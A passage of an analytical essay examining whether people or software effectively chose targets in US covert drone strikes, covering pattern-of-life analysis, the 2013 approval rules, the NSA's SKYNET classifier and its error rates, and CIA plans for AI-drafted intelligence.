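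Others held the same view without making the legal argument. The Kurzweil Library's *The world as free-fire zone* (2013) quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, who denied that the drone's rise was a case of technology running amok. He called it "the result of human decision", and thought the drone's chief danger was that it let commanders fool themselves into thinking they were not at war. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, supports many criticisms of how and where the United States used drones but rejects the idea that they are "killer robots".

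This agreement is some evidence for the view, because these critics had no reason to protect the programme. If they had believed that machines were choosing the victims, they could have added that to their charges. But international law applies to states and people, so a lawyer looks for the official who broke a rule and may pay less attention to how that official formed his beliefs.

### Whether distance turns killing into a game

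One objection is that people do decide, but decide badly. Alston warned that crews who see the battlefield only on screens may develop a "Playstation" mentality. O'Connell supported this concern with theory from Dave Grossman, a US Army officer who wrote a book on how soldiers overcome their reluctance to kill. The factors he lists are all present in a drone crew: the demands of authority, the comfort of acting in a group, and distance from the victim, which can be physical, cultural or mechanical, as when a screen makes the killing seem unreal.

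But Grossman published his book in 1996, before armed drones existed, so his account gives a reason to expect callousness in drone crews but is not evidence of it. By November 2010 O'Connell herself was reporting anecdotes that suggested the opposite. Unlike a bomber pilot, who flies off, a drone can stay over the site and send back clear video of what its missile did. She called for research into the effect on crews. Anderson dismissed the video-game picture because it didn't match anything he had heard from professionals. His comparison with the navy is less helpful on this point, because missile crews on ships could be callous too.

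*Drones Risk and Moral Injury* treats drone operators as possible victims of their own violence. A moral injury, in this sense, comes from a person's judgement that he has betrayed a deep belief about how a good person behaves. Unlike the trauma of fearing for one's life, it can affect an operator who was never in danger.

Moral injury among drone operators would be evidence against the comparison of their work to a game, because people do not usually feel that they have betrayed their principles by playing one. It would also show that some operators regard the killing as their own act, which fits the view that a person is still the agent.

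Distress among drone crews would not show that the operator made the decision. A lorry driver may feel terrible for years after killing a child in an accident he could not have avoided, and a pilot who fires on an order may feel the same about a target that somebody else selected. Distress is also a poor guide to the quality of a judgement, since a crew can suffer over a strike that was right and feel untroubled by one that was wrong. Even a reliable count of crews with symptoms would have to be compared with a count for crews of ordinary aircraft to show that remote killing was the cause, because long shifts could produce some of the same symptoms.

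Investigations of particular attacks provide more evidence about judgement. The US Army examined one in Afghanistan in February 2010 that killed civilians, and faulted the drone crews in its report. The finding counts against the view that remote crews see more clearly, but it also presupposes that the crews had a judgement to make.

### What a person at the trigger leaves open

The view that people decide is strongest where someone had a real chance to refuse a strike and did. Brennan said that officials had many times reviewed a proposed target and concluded that lethal force was not justified, and that they had called off strikes to spare civilians. If so, those officials were making the decisions, because they had the time, information and authority to refuse.

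However, his account covers strikes on "specific" members of al-Qaeda. In a signature strike, officials have no name to review. Alston noted in 2010 that the CIA reportedly did not have to identify a target by name and could rely on surveillance and a "pattern of life", meaning a person's observed habits. Anderson adds that some attacks in Pakistan targeted whole camps of Taliban fighters, without anyone picking out individuals. Someone still approved these attacks, but without the careful weighing of one man's case, which is the best evidence that people were deciding.

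The crew's own judgement may also be less independent than it looks. O'Connell, relying on P. W. Singer, wrote that pilots tend to defer to the computer if it registers that a target is carrying a recently fired gun. She thought the computer was becoming autonomous in practice, though not technically. Four months later she wrote that drone software merely advised its operators. Both statements can be true, because software that only advises can still determine the outcome if nobody contradicts it. She gave no figures for how often pilots deferred, so the claim that the CIA's crews did so remains a suspicion.

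Naming a target does not explain how officials identified him. Brennan's procedure begins when officials assess that a suspect is dangerous, and he declined to discuss how the agencies identified anyone. Suppose software had marked a telephone as belonging to an al-Qaeda courier because of the numbers it called. Officials could then debate for a week whether the courier was dangerous enough to kill, and a crew could watch his house for another week, without anyone asking whether the man with the telephone was a courier.

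## The view that decisions pass to machines before anyone approves a strike

Some writers on drones focus mainly on how officials come to believe that a man is an al-Qaeda courier. They agree that a person approves every strike, but they argue that software settles more and more of the questions on which the approval rests, such as who looks suspicious, what counts as a match between a telephone and a suspect, and which options reach the commander. On this view, nobody ever hands over the decision to kill, but software may have settled most of it before an official approves the strike.

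The type of aircraft hardly matters to whether this view is right. If software picked out the wrong man, he would still be the wrong man whether a drone, a crewed jet or a squad of soldiers went after him. We therefore can't settle the question by pointing out that a drone has no one on board, or that a pilot in Nevada flies it.

### Activity in place of identity

*Theorizing the Drone* (Chamayou, 2015), a set of excerpts from the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's book *A Theory of the Drone*, explains "pattern of life" analysis, the method behind signature strikes. Analysts map where a person goes and when. From intercepted calls they add the people he talks to and estimate how much each contact matters. Chamayou compares the result to Facebook, Google Maps and an Outlook calendar laid on top of one another. It shows the person's habits, so analysts can predict where he will be on a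 Saturday. If he takes a different road one morning and meets someone in an unusual place, that departure from his own routine can be enough to make him a suspect.

Pattern-of-life analysis can start with everybody's movements, rather than with a name as a conventional manhunt does, and look for people who seem important in the network. Their names may come later or not at all. Chamayou writes that "activity becomes an alternative to identity." The file on such a person grows with each new record, and he writes that once it is thick enough it will constitute a death warrant, though the people adding records need not think of any of them as a decision to kill.

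He mainly objects that the method counts contacts regardless of what they are about. He quotes the journalist Gareth Porter, who wrote that someone whose telephone records showed several links to numbers on the US military's "kill/capture" list was likely to end up on the list too. But a militant's brother, his landlord and the man who repairs his motorcycle all have reasons to call him. If analysts add the landlord to the list, people who call the landlord also look suspicious.

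On 2 September 2010 American authorities announced that they had killed an important Taliban leader in Afghanistan. According to Chamayou, the missiles had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a civilian campaigning in an election, and nine other people. The analysts had concentrated on SIM card data, intercepted calls and graphs of social networks. Special forces troops told the journalist Kate Clark that they were "not tracking the name, but targeting the telephones". Six months later, a strike at Datta Khel in Pakistan hit a group of men holding a jirga, a traditional assembly, to resolve a local dispute. Their behaviour had supposedly matched that of militants.

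In both cases people misread a pattern, but Chamayou's account doesn't show that software interpreted it in either one. At Datta Khel, someone may have misjudged what the video showed. In Amanullah's case, analysts relied on telephones when they could have asked who the man was. Chamayou objects to the method itself, which lets an organisation avoid asking who a person is, whether a clerk or a computer applies it. Software makes it practical to apply the method to a whole district.

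### Where the categories come from

Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, argues that claims of precision confuse whether a missile hits what it was aimed at with whether that was a legitimate target. Improving the missile does not help to identify legitimate targets. She recalls a similar distinction from the 1980s dispute over American missile defence, when critics pointed out that a system can meet its specification even though the specification does not fit the world. A program told to find every telephone that rang a listed number six times in a month may work perfectly, even if none of the owners is a militant.

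Suchman also argues that a classification scheme helps to create the categories it appears to discover. Letitia Long, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite and aerial imagery, had compared intelligence gathering to searching the sea for something that may turn out not to be a fish. Her comparison implies that the fish is there before anyone looks for it. To analyse drone video by computer, however, engineers have to translate "activity" into movement, and movement into changes between frames that a machine can measure. The analysis leaves out whatever the computer cannot measure, such as the reason for a meeting. Suchman also asks which 38 categories people used to label 150,000 training images for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone footage.

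Suchman's argument needs only the modest claim that some targeting labels depend on how people define them. Whether a man carries messages for al-Qaeda is a matter of fact, but whether someone who once drove a commander to a wedding counts as an "associate" depends on a definition. Somebody has to choose that definition, because the data don't determine it. Once it is part of a program, analysts may apply it thousands of times without anyone having to defend it again. If Suchman means instead that nobody is a militant until a system labels him one, she undermines her own complaint, because the label could then never be wrong. Drawing on Suchman, *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) adds that turning lives into data creates a bias towards action, because security agencies use past records to preempt future threats.

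### From 10,000 records to one approval

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows where in the process choices are made. Suppose an intelligence agency has a month of metadata (who rang whom, when and from where) for 10,000 telephones in one district. A program scores each telephone by its calls to listed numbers, the nights it spends near marked compounds and sudden changes in its user's habits. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET was a real program of this general kind. The 200 highest-scoring telephones become alerts. Analysts turn 20 of these into files, each with a map, a photograph and a summary. An official reads the files and approves a strike on one man.

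| Step | Records excluded | Who or what excluded them | What the official could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records to 200 alerts | 9,800 | A score and a cut-off | Very little, unless someone explains the score and the cut-off |
| 200 alerts to 20 files | 180 | Analysts | Their reasons, if she asks and they kept notes |
| 20 files to one approval | 19 | The official | Everything in the files, but not what the analysts left out |

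The official rejected 19 people and the program rejected 9,800. The difference proves little, because hardly any of the 9,800 would have been in danger under any system. The important questions about a man who is killed are why he was among the 200 and whether anybody checked afterwards.

Suppose that ten of the telephones belong to couriers and the program flags nine of them. The other 191 alerts are false, even though the program has flagged fewer than 2 percent of the innocent telephones. If the analysts bring in new evidence, such as an informant's report or the place where each man works, most of the nine couriers may end up among the 20 files. If they only reread the same call records and cannot tell true alerts from false ones, the 20 files will contain about one courier on average. The official's chance of picking a courier from them is then about one in 22, unless she has evidence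 of her own. She may not be able to tell which kind of review the analysts did, because a file with a map, a photograph and a high score looks thorough either way.

The cut-off may have an equally arbitrary origin. An engineer might have set it at 200 because the analysts could read that many alerts in a week. In that case the number of analysts determined how suspicious a person had to look, and nobody considered whether that was suspicious enough. The official could ask about the cut-off only if she knew it existed.

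### Agency spread over people and machines

There are now several possible answers to the question of who decided. Someone decided that calls to listed numbers were grounds for suspicion. The program applied this rule and picked out a telephone. An analyst accepted that its owner was a courier, the official judged that a courier was dangerous enough to kill, and a crew fired. Many people can be involved even without software. According to Gregory's *Drone geographies*, keeping a patrol of four aircraft going around the clock involves 192 personnel, 133 of them outside the combat zone.

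Writers on "distributed agency" reject the assumption that a decision belongs to a single agent. Kennedy and Rengger made that assumption when they expected a new agent to replace the human one, and defenders of drones make it when they point to the person who gave the order. A paper listed in the conference programme of BISA (2026), the British International Studies Association, argues that humans and AI systems jointly constitute agency. AutoNorms, a research project on autonomous weapons, raised with the United Nations the related concern that people officially remain in control of selecting targets while their exact role in practice is in doubt.

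If "agency" only means affecting what happens, the program in the example has it, but so does the hill that blocks a telephone signal. If it means acting for reasons and being answerable for the act, only the people have it. It seems clearer to say that people and machines share the power to settle the outcome, but only the people have agency, and each of them may have only a small part of it. "Who decided?" then becomes several narrower questions, most of which can be answered if someone kept the records.

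### How the standard of control can fall

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, explain how software can take over much of targeting without anyone having debated and agreed to it. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour. Scholars have mostly studied norms that emerge from public debate, such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Bode and Huelss add procedural norms, which emerge from routine and concern what works well inside an organisation. A quick and efficient way of choosing targets becomes normal, and people may then come to regard it as appropriate.

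Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces the process to the 1960s, when armed forces wanted protection from low-flying anti-ship missiles that human crews were too slow to stop, so designers automated more and more of the work. In the French Crotale system, the machine does all the detection and tracking, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor. Air defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. By continuing to use such systems, states came to accept a reduced form of human control. Bode calls this result "not intentional" because it built up over decades from many separate choices. In notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) warns of "nominal" control, in which people appear to perform an important function but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do it.

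The history shows that a standard can fall without anyone choosing to lower it, but it is weaker evidence about the CIA, because a ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile while an agency watching a house may have weeks. Bode and Huelss also regard drones as manually controlled by people. The precedent they see in the American drone programme therefore concerns when killing is acceptable, and does not show that software had taken over choosing targets.

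Public opinion may make this shift towards machine decisions easier. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots*. In every country, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI, and unease about other uses was much weaker. Software that sorts telephone records may therefore spread without much public argument, even if it helps determine who is killed.

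### Clerks, card indexes and computers

An obvious objection is that commanders have always depended on staffs who decide what to show them. A general in 1944 saw a folder compiled by his intelligence officers, who had worked from card indexes that someone else had designed. If filtering information takes the decision away from the commander, this was happening long before computers. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that human analysts traditionally processed intelligence and that decision-support systems date from the 1970s. They also report that Israel has played down its targeting software by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet.

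Human staffs can also filter information badly. Suchman cites a study by Lindsay, who served with an American special operations task force in Iraq. He found that its targeting process reinforced the unit's narrow worldview and its preference for "direct action". The process kept producing targets at the expense of understanding the people who lived there. Suchman uses the study to dispute the military's claims to see clearly, but it also shows that an organisation can reinforce its own mistaken view even when people choose the targets.

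Software is faster than any staff, as defenders of the view can point out, but this gives the view little support. A program that sorts 10,000 records in a second leaves the official more time to think, if her superiors let her use that time. Speed becomes a problem if they ask for twenty approvals a day because the files now arrive faster. Bode reports that decision-support systems shorten the time available for human judgement, but the shortage comes from how an organisation uses them.

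A better reply is that software works on a much larger scale. No staff would have studied 10,000 telephones in case one of them belonged to a courier. Software makes everyone in the district a possible suspect, and a mistake in the scoring rule affects all of them at once, far more people than a careless clerk could affect through the files he handles. Scale also complicates the claim that decisions pass from people to machines, because nobody used to judge most of these people at all. A decision passes to software only where a score replaces the judgement of an informant or analyst who would otherwise have had to say why a particular man was suspect.

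Both software and intelligence agencies can be opaque. Bode and Huelss quote a warning that teams write programs with millions of lines of code and no single programmer knows the whole. No single person knows the whole of an intelligence agency either, and an informant's reasons may be secret. A simple rule that counts calls is easier to inspect than a clerk's hunch, since anyone with access can run it again with a different cut-off. A system that has learned its patterns from large amounts of data is much harder to examine. Unlike either system, the clerk can notice something nobody asked him to look for. If he had heard that the man with the telephone was campaigning in an election, he could have said so.

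The comparison with older staffs shows that filtering by itself doesn't take a decision away from people. But a decision may still pass to the machine when its score is the only evidence that a man is a courier and everyone afterwards accepts it. Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and they think the latter is more likely to displace human judgement about whom to kill. They concede that both kinds can make the same mistakes. The program in the example only produced alerts, but it was nominating targets, whatever the agency called it, if the analysts merely copied those alerts into files.

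Bode proposes letting the people who use such software compare its output with other sources and report their doubts to its developers, with written records throughout. In the example, the official would learn how the score worked, and an analyst would have to identify the man from evidence other than his telephone. These checks take some of the time the software saves, so an agency under pressure to produce names has a reason to skip them.

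## How the CIA chose its targets, and what software contributed

The CIA has never published an account of how it chose the people it killed. Outsiders have pieced one together from official statements, leaked documents and conversations with anonymous officials. Official rules show what the government told its staff to do, but not whether they did it. The people who wrote the leaked documents had no outside audience to impress, but a leaked slide can describe an experiment that was never used. Anonymous officials can describe particular strikes, but they choose what to leave out. Jaffer and Wessler (2012), in *First the 'targeted killing' campaign, then the targeted propaganda campaign*, complained that officials leaked only what made the CIA look effective and closely supervised. Both were lawyers at the ACLU, which had sued over parts of the programme.

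### The file on a named person

The fullest account of the early procedure comes from John Rizzo, a former acting general counsel of the CIA, who described it to *Newsweek* in 2011 under his own name. Analysts and operatives at the agency's Counterterrorism Center in Langley first reviewed informants' reports and other intelligence, according to PBS's *Inside the CIA's Kill List*. If they wanted to add a man to the target list, the center's lawyers wrote a cable arguing that he posed a grave threat to the United States. The center had about ten of these lawyers, and their cables often ran to as many as five pages, according to the interview excerpt in Schneier's *The CIA and Assassinations*. Michael Scheuer, a former CIA officer who found the lawyers too picky, remembered a two-page document with an appendix for anyone who wanted more detail.

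The lawyers frequently rejected proposals. But Chesney (2011) pointed out in *The CIA, Lawyers, and Targeting Decisions* that the interview left out the legal standard they applied. Without it, we can't easily tell whether the frequent refusals came from strict lawyers or careless analysts. The refusals suggest that the review was more than a formality, but they are weaker evidence about whether the facts in a file were right, since a lawyer would normally have to rely on the analysts for those.

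Who gave final approval varied by year and country. Alston's report of May 2010, based on press accounts, named the head of the clandestine service or his deputy. That August, after civilian deaths and growing protests in Pakistan, the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, announced that he would personally approve every drone strike there. PBS adds that strikes had not needed the director's approval since the first year after 9/11. Commanders in the region had the authority in Yemen, according to PBS. In Somalia, the White House approved the overall mission, and the CIA or the military's special operations command then only had to confirm the target's location several times.

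Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the *New York Times* gave a different account in May 2012, after interviewing three dozen current and former advisers to President Obama. They reported that Obama approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia, as well as the more complex and risky strikes in Pakistan, about a third of the total there. Both accounts rely largely on people the public cannot question, and either the practice in Yemen had changed or one account is wrong.

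### The 2013 rules

Better evidence exists for the period after 22 May 2013, when Obama issued the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). The government classified it top secret and released it with parts blacked out in 2016, so its authors were writing instructions for officials and not a defence for the public. It applied outside the United States and "areas of active hostilities". For a named person, it laid down these steps:

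1. The agency that would carry out the strike prepared an operational plan. Lawyers and senior officials from several departments reviewed it, and the president decided whether to approve it.
2. The agency's general counsel confirmed that the nominee would be a lawful target, and its staff wrote a profile of him. They had to use all the relevant intelligence that the agencies had circulated and, where appropriate, to point out gaps and contradictory reports.
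3. The National Counterterrorism Center, a separate body, wrote its own assessment. Lawyers from the National Security Council and the Justice Department joined the legal review.
4. The deputy heads of the departments considered whether the man posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". They had to take account of credible information that cast doubt on this.
5. If the heads of the departments agreed unanimously, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing, after informing the president. He could not delegate this approval. If they disagreed, or if the nominee was an American, the decision went to the president.

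Approval made a man eligible to be killed, but before a strike officials also needed near certainty that he was there and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. They had to conclude that nobody could capture him, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no reasonable alternative existed. Within 48 hours of the strike, the agency had to report on the operation, including its estimate of combatants killed and wounded and any collateral damage. Officials also had to review the list of approved names every year.

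The main change from the process Rizzo described was that people outside the CIA saw the file and could object to it. A second assessment could catch a mistaken identification, provided the people who wrote it looked for their own evidence. If they read the same intercepted calls as the CIA's analysts, they could easily have repeated the mistake.

The procedure for targets other than named people was looser. The operational plan had to list the types of target that would qualify, explain why attacks on them were necessary, and describe the agency's internal process for approving them. The agency could then nominate specific targets through that process. The unredacted examples are objects, such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores, and the redactions make it hard to tell how far the procedure also covered groups of unidentified men. Where it did, the president approved a category and the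 agency decided who fell into it.

The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) noted that the document gave no new insight into what kind of intelligence a decision to kill required. The contents of the profile are also blacked out. As far as anyone can tell from the released text, an analyst could have included a computer program's score in a profile without breaking any rule, or written the profile without using software.

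The rules also may not have fully covered the CIA's main campaign. In April 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Obama had secretly exempted strikes in Pakistan from the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans. Donald Trump's administration replaced the 2013 rules with new guidance (White House, 2017). Joe Biden's administration issued the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* in 2022.

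### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the CIA targets people for a pattern of behaviour, the "signature", without knowing their names. Suppose a drone films a dozen armed men exercising in a walled yard. To approve an attack, an official has to accept that the video shows what it seems to show and that men who behave like this are militants. The second assumption is weaker in a region where many men carry guns for ordinary reasons.

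Some officials thought the CIA took that step too easily. Jaffer and Wessler cite the *New York Times* article's report that State Department officials complained to the White House that the agency seemed to regard any "three guys doing jumping jacks" as a terrorist training camp. The complaint shows that people inside the government doubted the CIA's criteria, but the line about jumping jacks was presumably a joke, told by unnamed officials at a rival department, and can't establish what the criteria were.

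The same article reported that the government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. If true, this was a rule for counting the dead, and did not by itself allow the CIA to aim at any adult man. In May 2013 the White House published a summary of its new rules and denied in a footnote that officials deemed all military-aged men near a target to be combatants. The denial was on the record, while the article relied on anonymous advisers. Both could be accurate, because the denial describes policy in 2013 and the article describes what officials had been doing up to 2012.

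Such a counting rule would also have affected later strikes. An agency learns that a signature is unreliable by finding out that it has killed the wrong people. If its staff record every dead man as a militant unless someone proves otherwise, a bad signature produces the same record as a good one, and nobody has a reason to change it. The rule would also have made it easier for officials to predict that a strike would harm no civilians, since they could have cited the good results recorded for earlier strikes.

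The rule would also have reversed the usual presumption in the law of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones and Big Data?* explains that the Pentagon's law of war manual at the time rejected any such legal presumption. The article adds that the government put far more effort and technology into finding targets than into verifying that other people were civilians.

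### The strike that killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto

On 23 April 2015 Obama announced that an American strike in January had killed two hostages on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. One was Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor whom al-Qaeda had held since 2011. The other was Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker whom militants had kidnapped in 2012.

Obama took responsibility for the strike. He said the intelligence, which included hundreds of hours of surveillance, had indicated that the target was an al-Qaeda compound with no civilians in it. His press secretary, Josh Earnest, said that officials had met the near-certainty standard and that Obama had not approved this strike himself. Unnamed officials told reporters that the drone was the CIA's, that the agency had not known which militants were in the building, and that it had expected four dead but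 then watched people take six bodies out of the ruins.

Hundreds of hours of overhead video could miss two hostages because the camera only records people when they are outdoors, and captors keep hostages inside. Watching for longer does not help if the hostages never step outside. The officials seem to have treated the lack of any sign of civilians as evidence that there were none. That would be a reasonable inference about a family, who would come out to fetch water or visit neighbours, but it is a poor one when the civilians may be prisoners.

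The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American who had become an al-Qaeda leader. The White House said it had not targeted him and had not known he was there. Under the 2013 rules, only the president could approve killing an American nominee, after a separate legal analysis by the Justice Department. This safeguard had no effect in this case because it depended on officials knowing who was inside.

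Nothing made public suggests that software chose the compound or kept officials from detecting the hostages. The officials had months to act and could have waited or refused. They knew that they could not name the men in the building, and they decided that this was not reason enough to stop. The case shows that people can make such a decision themselves and still be badly wrong about whom they are killing.

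### Telephones as stand-ins for people

To attack a named person, the CIA also had to find him, and his mobile phone could help. A phone that is switched on keeps contacting nearby cell towers, so the network has a rough record of where it is. An aircraft can locate the phone more exactly by carrying a device that imitates a tower. Phones below connect to the device, and the crew can narrow down the signal's source as the aircraft moves.

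A phone's signal identifies the SIM card and the handset, each by its own number, and someone has to connect those numbers to a man. He may have lent the phone to his brother or swapped SIM cards with a friend. In February 2014 the journalists Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported that some Taliban leaders had their men mix up their SIM cards for this reason. Their main source, a former drone operator for the military's special operations command who spoke anonymously, said that in practice the crews were targeting a phone. Soldiers told Kate Clark much the same about the attack that killed Zabet Amanullah. Both accounts were of military strikes, but some of the leaked NSA documents that Scahill and Greenwald used concerned the CIA's operations.

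Someone has to put a phone on a list before the equipment locates it, and someone has to approve the strike afterwards. *Killed by mistake*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, goes too far in concluding from reports of this kind that software was deciding the location of the next strike. The danger, as in Amanullah's case, is that people rely on the phone and stop checking who is holding it.

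The CIA also used phones more cautiously. The Intercept (2015) reports that the agency used calling patterns to track an al-Qaeda courier, who led it to Osama bin Laden's hiding place. The calling patterns began that investigation, and the soldiers who eventually raided the house could see whom they were shooting.

Michael Hayden, who had directed the NSA and then the CIA, made the best-known remark on the subject in 2014: "We kill people based on metadata." He was debating the NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records with the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University. Cole had argued that metadata can reveal almost everything about a person's life, even without the content of any call. Hayden agreed and made the remark, then added that the government did not use *this* metadata, meaning the records of Americans, to kill people.

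Because Hayden spoke on the record and had run both agencies, his remark is good evidence that metadata contributed to killings. However, "based on" can mean anything from locating a man already identified by other evidence to picking out a stranger because of his calls. Hayden did not explain which he meant, as he was trying to reassure Americans about a different programme. He had also left the CIA in 2009, so he had no direct responsibility for later strikes.

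### SKYNET

The NSA tried to pick out strangers by how they used their phones, in a program called SKYNET. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a slide deck from June 2012 that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked.

The analysts were looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had the phones of a few known couriers and wanted to find other phones that behaved similarly. They scored all of the about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as telephone numbers) that they had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, rather than following calls outward from the known phones.

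They calculated 80 features for each one, describing its user's travel, contacts and daily routine. Couriers, for example, connected to more cell towers than most Pakistanis because they travelled more. The Intercept found other examples in a second set of slides, including overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls.

The NSA first tried a simple program that averaged the features of the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average. When the NSA set the threshold so that the program missed half of the couriers, it also flagged 20 percent of the other phones. A *random forest* that missed half of the couriers flagged only 0.18 percent of the other phones. This method builds many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Did this phone spend more than three nights away from home?" It builds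 each tree from a random part of the data, so that the trees make different mistakes, and combines their answers into a score.

The analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the mobile numbers in them. They added the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns to the training data, which reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008 percent.

Those error rates come from a very small test. The NSA had seven pairs of telephone numbers and SIM cards belonging to known couriers. It held back one pair at a time, trained the program on the others, and checked how highly the held-back pair scored. For comparison it used 100,000 phones drawn at random, whose owners it assumed to be innocent. A false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent is eight phones out of those 100,000, so a few more or fewer false alarms would have changed the rate a lot.

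Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, asked Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group to examine the slides. Ball said the results were worthless if the NSA had tested the program on records it had also used for training. The NSA did hold back each known courier, so this objection doesn't apply to the couriers. It is less clear whether the NSA trained and tested on the same 100,000 random phones. If it did, the program had already been trained to treat those phones as belonging to innocent people, and the measured false-alarm rate would be too low.

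Ball's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the seven couriers came from one connected group, while the random phones mostly belonged to unconnected people. A courier who shares contacts with the other six is easier to find than one who works for a different network. The program may therefore have learned to recognise this group, and could have missed couriers who lived differently.

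### How many flagged phones would belong to couriers

Even if the error rates were right, most of the flagged phones could belong to innocent people. The program would wrongly flag 0.008 percent of 55 million phones, or 4,400. The slides do not give the number of real couriers, but if there were 2,000, the program would find half of them, or 1,000. About 18.5 percent of the 5,400 flagged phones would then belong to couriers.

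The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| False-alarm rate | Couriers assumed to exist | Phones wrongly flagged | Couriers found | Couriers among flagged phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | 2,000 | 4,400 | 1,000 | 18.5% |
| 0.008% | 200 | 4,400 | 100 | 2.2% |
| 0.18% | 2,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

These figures count phones, and one person may have several. Grothoff and Porup also apply the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population and get about 15,000 people, but the NSA had data on only 55 million phones.

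George Danezis, a computer scientist they interviewed, explained that the program could do better if analysts applied it only to people within two steps of a suspect in the network of calls, because a larger share of them would be couriers. If 1,000 of 50,000 such phones belonged to couriers, then at the same error rates the program would find 500 couriers and wrongly flag about four other people. But its error rates would probably be higher, because a militant's friends and relatives resemble a courier more than a random Pakistani does. The NSA had found that its first method did much worse when the agency changed the comparison group to people who had stayed in the region.

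The NSA also ran the random forest on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average, so the scores carried some information. However, a person under surveillance isn't necessarily a courier. The visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's spy agency and somebody described only as "Sikh Extremist", according to The Intercept.

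Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden and received several of his recorded messages for broadcast. The NSA presented him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The high score made sense because the program searched for people who travel and communicate like couriers, and metadata doesn't show whether someone is collecting a tape for al-Qaeda or for a television station.

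Someone else could have noticed the difference, but apparently nobody did. The slide about Zaidan includes a number from the government's terrorist watch list, so officials had probably classified him as a suspect before the program scored him. Their file and the program's score then seemed to confirm each other, though both may have been based on the same visits and phone calls.

### Whether a score ever led to a strike

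No public evidence links a SKYNET score to a drone strike. Grothoff and Porup suggest in their headline that the program may have killed thousands, but they admit in the article that they don't know what happened after it flagged someone. The NSA's slides describe preliminary results, and the agency would not tell The Intercept how it used them. The ACLU's summary of another NSA slide deck, titled *SKYNET* (2015), lists a stage of "analytic triage" alongside the automated analysis, which suggests that a person or a program sorted the results before anyone acted on them.

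According to Just Security, the government probably did not use SKYNET alone to select targets, and metadata was more likely one of several sources for analysts and commanders. The program's purpose of finding couriers also supports this view. A courier can lead an agency to the person he works for, as bin Laden's courier did, and the agency loses that lead if it kills him at once.

SKYNET may still have contributed indirectly. Suppose analysts watched a man only because the program gave him a high score. They might film him at a militant's house, write a profile from the film, and nominate him for a strike. The final file might not mention SKYNET, even though he would have lived if the program had scored him lower. His death would support the view that software narrows the choice before anyone approves a strike, but people would still have decided that the new evidence was good enough. Only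 the agencies' records could show whether this happened.

### AI in the CIA's analysis in 2026

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as the agency's first produced without human involvement. Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all the CIA's analysis platforms within two years. The agency had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year, for tasks such as data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

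Ellis said that people would still make the important decisions and that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But according to Defense One (2026), the tasks he listed for it included drafting key judgments, as well as editing and picking out trends. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, and a busy official may read nothing else. Ellis also said that within a decade the CIA would treat AI tools as an "autonomous mission partner".

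His remarks are good evidence of what the agency plans, because he made them publicly while in office, but weaker evidence that analysts will keep doing the thinking. That depends on how much time they get to check a draft. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wanted every officer to have the new tools and said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach".

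None of the tasks Ellis described was choosing people to kill. But a targeting file is also intelligence analysis, with a judgment about who a man is and what he has done. Officials could keep the decision to strike, as Ellis promised, while relying on a judgment that software had drafted. The profiles required in 2013 had to point out gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. If software drafts such a profile, an analyst has to go back to the original reports to tell whether it has left out a gap or contradiction.

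## What the record of US covert strikes shows

The 2013 rules and the leaked slides describe how officials meant to choose their targets. We have to rely on casualty counts to learn whom the missiles killed, and these counts differ widely. The US government admitted killing between 64 and 116 non-combatants in strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, counted between 380 and 801 civilian deaths for the same years.

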